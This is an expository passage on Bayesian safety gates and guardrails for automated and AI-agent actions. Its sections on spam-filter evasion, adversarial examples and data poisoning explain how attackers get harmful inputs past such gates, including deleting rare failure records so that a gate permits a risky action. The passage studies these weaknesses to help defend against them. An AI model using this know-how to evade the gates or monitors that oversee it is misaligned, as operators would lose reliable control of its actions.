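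Dalvi and colleagues measured the effect on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 junk messages. Their simulated spammer knew the filter exactly. The table gives the results when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times the penalty for missing a junk one.

| What the spammer could do | Junk missed by the standard filter | Junk missed by the adversary-aware filter |
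|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adversary-aware filter corrects the likelihood. It calculates how probable a message is if it is junk by adding up the probabilities of all the original junk messages that the spammer would have turned into this one. In the payment example, this correction changes 0.001 to 1. When the spammer added words, the adversary-aware filter blocked no legitimate messages, while the standard filter blocked two. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer who disguises junk rarely sends it unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised junk is more likely to be legitimate.

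These results assume that the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs and that the spammer doesn't expect a correction. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, their strategies never settled. The filter began to treat the spammer's favourite words as signs of spam, the spammer dropped them, and the words became useful again.

Real spammers know less than this simulated one. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They set the filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to labelling errors. They estimated how many extra words would get half of the blocked spam past the filters.

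| What the spammer could learn about the filter | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only guesses from public text | 112 | 149 |
| Results of about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Results of about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Random dictionary words backfired and made messages look more like junk, probably because so much junk already contained them.

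A filter that models ordinary mail more accurately can be a worse defence against spammers. The maximum entropy filter learns the weights of all its words together, without assuming that the words are independent. It missed 31% less junk than naive Bayes at the same rate of false blocks, but it was easier to defeat once spammers could test it, because it gave some words very large weights.

Naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam when the attacks added up to 100 words to each message. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filter on examples of the altered messages, it blocked slightly more spam than before the attack. They call these experiments preliminary. Retraining works only if operators can collect labelled examples and retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

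### Do Bayesian neural networks resist attack?

Neural networks have a related weakness. They can misclassify an image after a change too small for people to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They usually find one using the gradient, which measures how a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's error.

Bayesian neural networks might resist attacks that alter images, because the networks they average should give different predictions for an altered image that is unlike the training data. A gate could then block the image because the prediction is too uncertain.

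Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a theorem with two conditions. The model must recognise every variation of the training examples that leaves their label unchanged, such as a shifted digit. Its uncertainty must also rise quickly enough outside small neighbourhoods of those examples and their variations. When both conditions hold, the model has no adversarial examples, because every input is either close to a familiar one, where the model classifies it correctly, or far away, where the model has low confidence.

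The second condition assumes much of what a gate needs, and Gal and Smith stress that they haven't proved that such a network exists. They tested how close a real network comes by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on artificial images of three digits. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attack changed 14% of the Bayesian network's answers and 52% of an ordinary network's. But random noise of the same size changed more of the Bayesian network's answers (10%) than the ordinary network's (3%).

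Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) gave a different argument in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. Real images fill only a thin surface within the space of possible pixel values. Networks that perfectly fit the data agree on that surface, but their outputs can slope in any direction away from it. For every network whose output slopes one way, another fits equally well and slopes the opposite way. These slopes cancel when averaged over the posterior, so the average gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow.

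The earlier example of two temperature sensors that always agreed in training shows how this works. The data determine only that the two weights add up to 1. If the first reading rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, a model with weights of 3 and −2 raises its prediction by 5, a model with weights of −2 and 3 lowers its prediction by 5, and the posterior average, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, doesn't change.

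The theorem of Carbone and colleagues assumes unlimited data, a very large and fully trained network, the exact posterior and a prior that favours none of the networks that fit the data. They acknowledge that no real network reaches this limit and that they cannot rigorously check how close one comes. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), largely the same group calls the earlier conclusion a conjecture. They prove it for infinitely wide networks when the data lie in a flat subspace, as the two sensor readings do, and expect it to hold approximately for curved surfaces. A zero average slope at one point also doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same a short distance away.

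In Carbone and colleagues' experiments, gradient attacks missed damaging changes and so made an HMC network look more robust than it was. With changes of up to 0.1, the network classified 96% of handwritten digits correctly under a one-step gradient attack and 97% under a repeated one, but only 85% under random changes of the same size. An attacker can always use random changes, so accuracy under the best possible attack was at most 85%.

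Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found out why in *Attacking Bayes*. The code that generated the attacks converted scores into probabilities twice, which weakened the attacks. It also averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of attacking their average prediction, and numerical overflow set many gradients to zero. After correcting these faults, Feng and colleagues broke the networks almost completely. The table compares results for repeated gradient attacks.

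| Images and network | Largest pixel change | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, HMC, Carbone and colleagues | 0.1 | 97% |
| Digits, HMC, re-tested by Feng and colleagues | 0.3 | 2% |
| Clothing, HMC, Carbone and colleagues | 0.1 | 83% |
| Clothing, HMC, Feng and colleagues' own network | 0.1 | 7% |
| Clothing, ordinary network, Feng and colleagues | 0.1 | 8% |

The two results for digits aren't directly comparable, because the re-test allowed changes three times as large. The clothing tests used the same limit as each other, though on different networks, and their results differ by almost as much. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller changes and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks over ordinary ones.

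They don't dispute the theory. Their HMC tests used a network with only about 100,000 weights, and they leave open whether larger networks would do better. A gate has to use a posterior that someone can compute, and the evidence that such posteriors have built-in protection has largely disappeared, though a defender can still say that nobody has yet attacked the idealised posterior.

### Changing the confidence instead of the answer

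Many gates use a network's confidence as well as its answer. Suppose a gate blocks any action with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of being unsafe. It blocks an action if the network's probability that the action is safe is 99.9%, but permits it if the probability is 99.995%, even though the network classifies the action as safe either way. An adversary can therefore gain a false pass by raising the network's confidence without changing its answer, or cause false blocks by lowering its confidence on harmless inputs.

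*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops attacks on single predictions and on the entire posterior predictive distribution. Attacks on the entire distribution matter for any gate that uses the probability of an extreme outcome. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that made networks less certain of their correct answers and more certain of their wrong ones. Monitoring accuracy wouldn't reveal such an attack, but the attacker needs to know the right answers.

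Feng and colleagues tested whether a network's uncertainty could reveal altered images. They mixed equal numbers of normal and altered digits, rejected the most uncertain images first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over every rejection rate from 0 to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejected the normal images first 12.5%. In a second test, they mixed digits with pictures of clothing, which a digit classifier should reject, and altered the clothing pictures to make the network confident about them.

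| Method | Altered digits | Altered clothing |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60% | 47% |
| Dropout | 27% | 20% |
| Standard variational inference | 20% | 18% |
| A newer variational method | 18% | 15% |

Without an attack, all four methods scored about 84% in the second test. Under attack, the three methods that need less compute mostly kept the clothing and rejected the digits, so a gate that relied on their uncertainty would have done better by choosing at random. HMC scored higher, at 60%, which suggests that a more accurate posterior has some value here. But 60% is much closer to random rejection than to perfect detection, and in the first test HMC's score fell to 41% when the normal and altered images were both of clothing.

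The attacker in these tests knew the whole model and could sample from its posterior. Feng and colleagues didn't test attackers without that access, so their results show how badly the model's uncertainty can mislead a gate, but not how often it would in practice.

### Poisoning the data behind a posterior

Retraining a spam filter on recent mail defends against new tricks, but it also lets spammers influence the training data, an attack called poisoning. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), an article in the computer-security magazine Virus Bulletin, reviews an early experiment in which poisoning made a filter more likely to classify any message as junk, so it blocked more legitimate mail. In later experiments, attackers who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable.

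Poisoning doesn't require forged data. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study attackers who only delete or copy genuine records. Each record i gets a weight wᵢ, which is 0 if the attacker deletes it, 1 if it is unchanged and k if there are k copies. The posterior becomes

p(θ | data, w) ∝ p(θ) × p(x₁ | θ)^w₁ × … × p(xₙ | θ)^wₙ

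Tempering, described earlier, allows for a flawed model by giving every record the same weight, whereas an attacker chooses each record's weight separately. Carreau and colleagues report that small changes can shift the posterior substantially, and that an attacker can distort one conclusion while hardly disturbing the others. Checks on those other conclusions would then not reveal the distortion.

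These attacks aimed at a complete target posterior. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, extend them to attackers who care only about a few posterior quantities, or only about the decision. Their starting point is a formula for the influence of a single record. If its weight increases slightly, the posterior average of a quantity h changes at the rate

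covariance of h(θ) and log p(xᵢ | θ), taken over the posterior

A record therefore raises the average of h if it is more probable under values of θ where h is high.

For the restart script with one failure in 98 restarts, the predicted risk of failure is 2%. The formula gives an influence of 0.98 percentage points for the failure and −0.02 for each success, a 49-fold difference in size. Deleting the failure record lowers the predicted risk to 1%, so a gate with a 1.5% threshold would permit a restart that it should have blocked. An attacker who could only copy records of successful restarts would need 34 copies to get the same decision. When failures are rare, a few records contain most of the evidence against an action, which makes them valuable targets.

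Naveiro and colleagues experimented with regression and hierarchical models, and in one case deleting a handful of observations reversed a Bayesian decision. They assume the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, and also the decision maker's losses if the attack targets the decision itself. Few outsiders would know all this, but an insider with access to the logs might.

### Treating the attack as an unknown

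A Bayesian can reply that the gate's model left out the adversary and should include one. The adversary-aware spam filter does this, but it requires knowing the spammer's costs and strategy. Lowd and Meek called its assumptions unrealistic. Adversarial risk analysis relaxes them by putting a probability distribution over the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, then averaging over what such an attacker might do. The 2018 paper on adversarial classification takes this approach.

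Allowing for a change in fraudsters' behavior can block many honest payments. If the payment company thinks there is a 1% chance that all fraudsters have adopted the pattern of small purchases, the probability of that pattern in a fraudulent payment rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. The computed risk is then 1.1 in 1,000, just above the threshold, so the gate blocks every payment that fits the pattern, including a tenth of all honest payments. If the company puts the chance at 0.5%, the gate permits them all. The company would have little evidence for choosing between 0.5% and 1%, since old data contain no examples of a new attack.

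The model of the attacker can also be wrong. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a control system that estimates the probability that each of its sensors is under attack, updating it at every time step using alerts from an anomaly detector. To keep the calculation manageable, the paper assumes that attacks on different sensors are independent. If each of two sensors has a 1% chance of being under attack, independence gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are. But if someone who breaks into one sensor has a 50% chance of also breaking into the other, the chance is 1 in 200. A gate that assumes independence and accepts readings because two sensors agree would underestimate the chance that both are under attack by a factor of 50.

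Adversarial training includes attacked inputs in the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. According to Feng and colleagues, after nearly a decade of research it was the only approach whose measured robustness to standard-strength attacks had lasted. They object that existing Bayesian versions change the data in the likelihood, so the result no longer approximates the original model's posterior. It may still classify well, but its probabilities lose their usual justification. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tries to model the attack itself as an "adversarial channel" that alters inputs. Its tests include attacks on both uncertainty and accuracy, but use only handwritten digits and two small datasets.

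### What a guarantee costs

A certified bound is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the gate's decision, whatever method the attacker uses. In the spam example, if no word can divide the odds by more than 4, two extra words can reduce them at most 16-fold, so a message with odds above about 16,000 to 1 is certain to stay blocked. The same guarantee against 20 extra words would require odds above 10¹⁵ to 1. Certified bounds for neural networks are also limited to small changes, and Feng and colleagues note that these are much smaller than the changes the standard attacks use.

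Limiting the weight of each word makes such guarantees stronger. Lowd and Meek tried a prior that kept the maximum entropy filter's weights closer to zero. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. Even smaller weights might have helped further while making the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

Limiting each record's influence to defend against poisoning is risky when failures are rare. The most influential record in the restart example is the only failure, so reducing its weight would help the attacker. A safer method is to check whether the worst plausible tampering could have changed the decision. With a 2.5% threshold, the gate permits the next restart after one failure in 98 restarts. If an attacker might have deleted up to three failures, the predicted risk could be as high as 4.9%, so the gate should block the restart.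 The script would need another 98 restarts without a failure before the gate could permit one while still allowing for three deleted failures.

Operators can also use the influence formula defensively. Naveiro and colleagues point out that their method for finding the most damaging deletions can be used to check how robust a decision is. If removing one or two records would reverse the decision, someone should check those records, and look for missing ones, before the gate acts.

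## Selection, stopping and feedback when a gate is used many times

An adversary looks for harmful actions that a gate will permit. A system that honestly looks for the safest of many options can find them too, because the option that looks safest is often one whose risk the gate has underestimated. Errors like this appear only when a gate is used many times, as the system chooses among many estimates, checks the same data repeatedly, learns only from permitted actions, and accumulates thousands of small risks.

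### Choosing the option that looks safest

Suppose a planning system proposes 100 ways to do a task, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm. The gate estimates each risk separately, and its errors are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3. The lowest of 100 such errors is on average 2.5 standard deviations below zero, or 1.25 orders of magnitude, so the option that looks safest looks about 18 times safer than it is.

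With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the gate would wrongly permit each of these options 2.3% of the time, and at least one of the 100 options 90% of the time.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the problem and showed that even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. With three equally good options, the shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. The shortfall is smaller when the options differ in true value. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first reported, according to *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

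This also happens when a gate applies a threshold instead of picking a winner. Suppose the true risks of different actions vary around 1 in 1,000 by half an order of magnitude, the errors in the gate's estimates are just as large, and the gate permits every action with an estimated risk below 1 in 10,000. It permits about 8% of actions. Their estimated risks average 1 in 18,000, but they do harm about 1 time in 3,100, three times as often as the threshold is meant to allow. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes the same effect in a series of choices between two options. Each choice may be the best given the data, but adding up the expected payoffs of the chosen options overstates the value of the series.

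### Why only the right prior removes the bias

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. Let v be the estimated logarithm of a risk, with error variance σ², and let the true logarithms vary around an average μ with variance τ². The posterior for the true value is then centred on

μ + (v − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This pulls every estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when the errors are large compared with the real differences. In the example with 100 equally risky options, τ is zero, so the correct posterior puts every option's risk at 1 in 1,000 and the gate permits none.

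Selection doesn't bias this posterior, because the posterior already accounts for all the estimates and the choice depends only on them, so learning which option was lowest adds no information. The raw estimates are unbiased in the different sense that, for a fixed true value, their possible errors average to zero. Picking the lowest estimate favours errors that make an estimate too low.

The argument fails if the prior is wrong. In the table, the true risks of 100 options vary by half an order of magnitude, and the option that looks safest is typically 7.7 times safer than the average one.

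| Spread of true risks that the prior assumes | How much safer than average the option looks | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (the raw estimate) | 59 times | 7.7 times too safe |
| 1 order of magnitude | 26 times | 3.4 times too safe |
| Half an order of magnitude (correct) | 7.7 times | none |
| A quarter of an order of magnitude | 2.3 times | 3.4 times too risky |

An analyst might choose a wide prior out of modesty, but a prior that is too wide leads to false passes. An operator with many options can estimate the spread of the true effects, τ, from the data if the noise level, σ, is known, because the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ². Software companies face this problem when they use the same experiments to choose new features and to measure their benefits. Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose a Bayesian correction that adjusts how far each experiment's estimate is pulled toward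 the prior mean, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of prior.

If all the estimates are equally precise, the correction changes the risks but not their order. Otherwise it can change which option is best. Suppose two options come from the same population. The first has an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000, with an error of a tenth of an order of magnitude. The second has an estimated risk of 1 in 30,000, with an error of half an order of magnitude. The correction raises the risks to about 1 in 9,200 for the first and 1 in 5,500 for the second, so the first is the better choice.

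A simpler remedy is to estimate the winner's risk again from fresh data and use only the new estimate. This requires one extra evaluation and cuts the chance of a false pass in the first example from 90% to 2%. If the planner can respond to each failed check by submitting the next option that passed the first time, the chance rises to 5%. The error in the new estimate also has to be independent of the error in the old one, so running the same flawed model again would not help.

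### Checking until the answer is good enough

The timing of a gate's decision can also depend on the data. Suppose the company with the restart script checks the record after every restart and removes human supervision as soon as the posterior probability that the script is safe enough exceeds a threshold. Such repeated checking invalidates an ordinary classical test, but many Bayesians hold that it does not affect their inferences.

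They argue that if the decision to stop depends only on the data, the probability of stopping, given those data, is the same for every failure rate θ, so it cancels out of Bayes' theorem. After one failure in 98 restarts, the flat prior gives Beta(2, 98) whether the company planned 98 restarts or stopped there because it liked the result.

In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder illustrated the claim with a simulation, which *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeats and extends. The simulation compares two hypotheses, that an effect is zero and that its size comes from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each of 40,000 simulated experiments, half under each hypothesis, collected data until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or there were 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with any given odds, the two hypotheses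 were true in about that ratio.

Bayes' theorem guarantees this calibration only on average over the prior, not for each true value. Suppose a software company tests a feature that has no effect, uses a flat prior, and releases the feature if the probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5% at any of several equally spaced checks.

| Number of checks | Chance of releasing the useless feature |
|---|---|
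| 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 19% |
| No limit | 100% |

A feature that does very slight harm would get through almost as often in the first hundred checks. The Bayesian guarantee doesn't describe the company's situation if most of its features do almost nothing, because it relies on a prior under which most effects are large and such features are rare.

De Heide and Grünwald object that hardly anyone believes the priors in common use. In their main example, a researcher tests a new fertiliser using a popular default prior, the Cauchy distribution, for the size of the effect. For a crop that normally grows to 2 metres, this prior can imply a chance of more than 1 in 20 that the fertiliser adds at least 6 metres. They ran the simulation again with a fixed, more modest effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The stated odds were slightly off when the sample size was fixed, and much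 too high in the experiments that optional stopping ended early.

With Rouder's simpler prior, we can calculate the size of this error exactly. Suppose half the experiments have no effect, the other half have an effect of 0.3, and an experiment reaches odds of 10 to 1 in favour of an effect. If it does so after 25 observations, the real odds are about 12 to 1. After 10 observations they are 4.5 to 1, and after a single observation 1.4 to 1. Under this prior, effects are typically around 1, which is large enough to produce convincing data quickly in many experiments. An effect of 0.3 seldom does, so most experiments that reach 10 to 1 early do so by luck.

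De Heide and Grünwald suggest using a bet to test whether someone believes a prior. The Jeffreys prior makes a coin's bias about ten times as likely to lie within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as within 0.01 of one half. Anyone who believed it should be glad to accept a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses a dollar in the second. They asked several Bayesians who were willing to use this prior, and most refused the bet. The standard recipe for the Jeffreys prior also gives different priors for different stopping rules, so an analyst who follows it can't claim that the stopping rule makes no difference.

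Optional stopping still has practical advantages. De Heide and Grünwald cite simulations by Schönbrodt and colleagues of a design that collected at least 20 observations and then stopped once the odds reached 7 to 1 either way. The design missed fewer than 4% of effects of 0.3 or more, and on average needed considerably less data than a standard test. The minimum prevents very early stops, when the stated odds are least reliable.

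Another guarantee doesn't depend on the prior for the effect. It applies when the hypothesis of no effect fully specifies the distribution of the data and the two hypotheses start at even odds. If there is no effect, the chance that the odds against that hypothesis ever reach K to 1 is then at most 1/K, however often anyone checks. Relying on this guarantee requires more data than a test with one planned check. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 2.5% in Rouder's set-up, the gate has to wait for odds of 40 to 1. After 100 observations, that requires an estimate about 3.5 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.2 for the test with one planned check.

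Such odds are an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, use e-values for a related problem, in which someone sets the threshold after seeing the data. With a Bayesian gate, an operator who learns that the stakes have changed can simply recalculate the threshold and compare it with the same posterior. But as Chugg and colleagues point out, no limit on the gate's false alarms holds for every prior. E-values provide a limit, though when the threshold depends on the data, the limit applies to the expected loss instead of the error rate.

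### Refusals that nobody can check

A gate that keeps learning usually gets outcome data only for the actions it permits, so a mistaken block can become permanent. Suppose a gate blocks any type of action with a predicted failure risk above 5%, and starts each new type with a Beta(1, 24) prior, which predicts a risk of 4%. One type has a true failure rate of 1%. If it fails in any of its first 14 uses, which has a 13% chance, its predicted risk rises above 5%. The gate then blocks it forever, because no more data come in. Permitting a dangerous type is a mistake that tends to correct itself, because the type will produce failures that raise its predicted risk.

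A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied such missing outcomes in areas such as criminal justice and health care. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that a model trained on such records predicts what will happen to people whom a judge would release, although its users want predictions for people in general.

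Retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that we can read as a lender whose applicants all repay. One group makes up 90% of applicants and another 10%, and whatever the lender's simple model counts in favour of one group, it must count equally against the other. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best such model would accept everybody. But if the lender starts out slightly in favour of the small group, it lends only to that group, sees every loan repaid, and concludes that membership is the strongest possible sign of reliability. It then keeps refusing the other 90%. The model is artificially rigid, but this happens without any change in the population.

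The gap in the records also makes it hard to test a replacement gate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working on software for a small-loans company. The records showed whether borrowers had repaid the loans that officers approved and the software would have refused, but they couldn't show this for loans that officers refused and the software would have approved, because those loans were never made. Suppose an old gate blocked 10% of actions and a new one would permit half of those. The log doesn't show how many of these extra actions would cause harm, so the harmful ones could make up anywhere from 0% to 5% of all actions. The top of that range is 500 times the limit for an operator that accepts harm in 1 in 10,000 actions.

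Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency among human decision-makers. The more lenient ones approve some cases that stricter ones would refuse, so the outcomes of those cases can be observed. A single automated gate that applies the same rule to everyone has no such differences. D'Amour discusses a newer method that compares two groups of human decision-makers in a randomised trial. This narrows the range of possible results for an untested system, but the outcomes of cases that both groups refuse remain unknown.

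### What exploration and audits cost

The direct remedy is exploration, which means randomly allowing some actions the gate would otherwise block, to see what happens. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of exploration for a gate that predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task is worth the compute it uses. The gate was scored on how well it ranks useful attempts above useless ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

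| Share of blocked attempts run anyway | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.75 |

Without exploration, the gate was barely better than guessing. The scores varied a lot between repetitions, so the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain. In its standard set-up, the gate skipped 68% of attempts. At that rate, running 20% of the skipped attempts would increase the number of attempts run by more than 40%.

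This gate's mistakes only waste money, but for a gate that prevents harm, exploration means deliberately permitting actions that look dangerous. If the harmless type of action above fails on its first use, the gate needs 14 successes in a row to unblock it, which takes about 1,400 requests if it explores 1% of blocked requests. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a flat prior, it would need around 10,000 successes and a million requests. If the action had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, exploration would typically cause one after about 100 trials.

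Exploration is therefore worthwhile only when a failure does little harm and the knowledge will be useful many times. Suppose an action is equally likely to be always harmless, with a gain of 1 each time, or always harmful, with a loss of 3 each time. Permitting it once has an expected value of −1. If the action will be proposed ten more times, permitting it the first time has an expected value of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 3 = 4, because the gate can then permit the other ten if the first was harmless and block them if it was harmful. With a loss of 10,000 instead of 3, the gate should block the action from the start. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, proves that the best policy in a simple version of this problem starts lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate.

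Random audits avoid the danger by sending some blocked actions to a human reviewer or a simulator. If a gate blocks 20,000 actions a year, reviewing a random 1,000 would estimate the share of mistaken refusals to within about three percentage points. But this measures the reviewer's opinion of what would have happened, and reviewers may make the same mistakes as the gate. The sample has to be random because user appeals would mostly reveal mistakes that someone had a reason to contest.

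Valdrighi and colleagues use the refused cases without observing their outcomes. Their method assumes only that each case's probability of a good outcome lies within a stated range, and trains the model to minimize an upper bound on its loss over that range. After one round of retraining, the model's distance from the one that full data would have produced is at most proportional to the share of refused cases times the average width of their ranges. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as training with every outcome. But if nothing is known about the refused cases, their ranges run from 0 to 1, and the guarantee is weak for a gate that refuses many cases.

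### Small risks that add up

Even a gate with accurate probabilities can permit a large total risk. If each permitted action independently has a probability c of doing harm, the probability that at least one of n actions does harm is

1 − (1 − c)^n

With c = 1 in 10,000, this is 1% after 100 actions, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000.

If the harms from separate actions add up, the threshold B / (B + L) weighs each action correctly. An operator who allows 10,000 actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, accepts about one harmful action in exchange for the benefits of the others. The per-action threshold is inadequate when losses don't add up, for example when the first disaster would bankrupt the company or when a hundred failures at once would be far worse than a hundred spread over ten years.

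Errors that many actions share make large losses more likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the gate's model has missed a hazard that gives every action a 1% chance of harm, and the actions are otherwise safe. Each action's probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, so the gate treats it the same as an independent risk of that size, and 10,000 actions cause one harm on average in either case. With the shared hazard, the chance of any harm is only 1%, but if the hazard exists, about 100 actions do harm. With independent risks, the chance of ten or more harmful actions is only about 1 in 9 million.

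Fast feedback limits the damage. In this example, the first harm proves that the hazard exists, and a gate that receives that outcome immediately can stop. If outcomes take a day to arrive and the gate allows 1,000 actions a day, about ten actions will cause harm before it can stop.

An operator can cap the total risk with a cumulative budget. The gate adds up the risks it has accepted and stops when the total reaches, say, 1%. This works because the probability of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the risks are independent. Spread over 10,000 actions, a 1% budget allows an average risk of 1 in a million per action, a hundredth of the usual threshold. Every copy of the system has to draw on the same budget, since a thousand copies with 1% each could together make harm almost certain. The gate also has to save its budget for the actions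 that matter most, or routine ones will use it up.

The budget is inaccurate if the probabilities in it are inaccurate. In the earlier example of a gate that permits actions with low raw estimates, 10,000 permitted actions would add 0.56 expected harms to the running total but cause 3.2 on average. A correct prior would fix that, but the budget must count the risk of an error shared by all the estimates separately. If there is a 1% chance that every risk is 100 times higher than computed, using up a 1% budget gives about a 1.6% chance of harm. The operator therefore has to estimate how likely the whole model is to be wrong, and the record of safe actions may contain little evidence about that.

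Research on cumulative limits has mostly addressed easier problems. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) studies a classifier that chooses which true outcomes to check and aims to keep its overall error rate below a limit throughout learning. Because the limit applies to the share of decisions that are wrong, the number of errors allowed still grows with the number of decisions.

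## Bayesian guardrails for AI agents

A cumulative risk budget works only if the probabilities it adds up aren't underestimates. This is hard to ensure for an AI agent, which can take actions that nobody has tried before. Bengio and colleagues propose a cautious gate for agents, which they call a guardrail. Before each action, it looks for theories of the world that remain plausible given the data, and uses the one that predicts the most harm instead of averaging over all of them.

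### The most cautious member of a committee

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose there are ten members. Nine put the chance that an action does harm at 1 in 100,000, and one puts it at 5%. The average is about 0.5%, so a gate with a 1% threshold permits the action, even though the member who put it at 5% may be right. A gate that uses the highest estimate blocks the action, and it can't underestimate the risk as long as one member's theory is right.

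Real theories differ in how well they fit the data, so the guardrail consults only those with a high enough posterior probability.

If each member really has a 10% chance of being right, the correct probability of harm is 0.5%, and this caution blocks an action that should be allowed given the losses the operator assigned. The argument for using the highest estimate is that the weights may be wrong. Even if the true theory has far too little weight, this doesn't matter as long as it has enough for the guardrail to include its estimate.

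### Two bounds on the probability of harm

Let τ be a theory, τ* the true theory, Z the data so far, x the situation and proposed action, and H the event that harm occurs. Then P(H | x, τ, Z) is the probability of harm under τ.

The simpler result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed process. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest value of

P(τ | Z) × P(H | x, τ, Z)

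which is the theory's posterior probability multiplied by the harm it predicts. After enough observations, the harm that this theory predicts is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory eventually has the highest posterior of all. From then on, another theory can have a larger product only by predicting more harm.

Operators can't tell when they have enough observations. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 1% and gives an action a 50% chance of harm, while a rival theory has a posterior of 99% and gives the same action a 1% chance of harm. Multiplying each posterior by the chance of harm gives 0.005 for the true theory and 0.0099 for the rival, so the guardrail picks the rival and reports a risk of 1%.

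An agent's data aren't independent, because each action affects what the agent observes next. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use a limit on how misleading the data can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however long the agent runs. If the prior is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 1 in 20,000.

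The inverse of the true theory's posterior can be compared to a share price. When the data come from the true theory, this price doesn't rise on average, so nobody can expect to profit from buying the share. The price therefore has at most a 5% chance of rising 20-fold, since otherwise a trader could buy now, sell at that point and expect a profit.

The guardrail lists the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. It then reports the highest probability of harm among the theories it has kept. If

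α < δ × P(τ*)

where P(τ*) is the prior of the true theory, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the reported risk is never below the true risk, for any action at any time. The bound applies to each action separately, so small risks can still add up.

A weaker version skips the list and divides the highest product of posterior and predicted harm by δ × P(τ*). With the numbers above, this division multiplies the product by 20,000. If a theory has a posterior of 50% and predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, the bound is 100%, which is useless.

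### What happens when the conditions fail

Both bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. The restart script described earlier fails 2% of the time, but the company's theories allow only for rates of 1% and 4%. If the company starts with even odds and sets α at 1 in 20,000, the guardrail at first keeps both theories and reports a risk of 4%, which is too high but safe. After about 4,100 restarts, the guardrail typically drops the 4% theory and the reported risk falls to 1%, half the true figure, so the additional data make the guardrail less safe.

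Choosing α requires knowing the prior probability of the true theory, but nobody knows which theory is true. One common kind of prior assigns a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ to a theory that takes b bits to describe. If the true theory takes 100 bits and δ is 5%, α has to be below 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail then includes theories that the data have almost ruled out, and some of these may predict harm from almost any action. An operator who raises α to make the agent useful may lose the guarantee without noticing.

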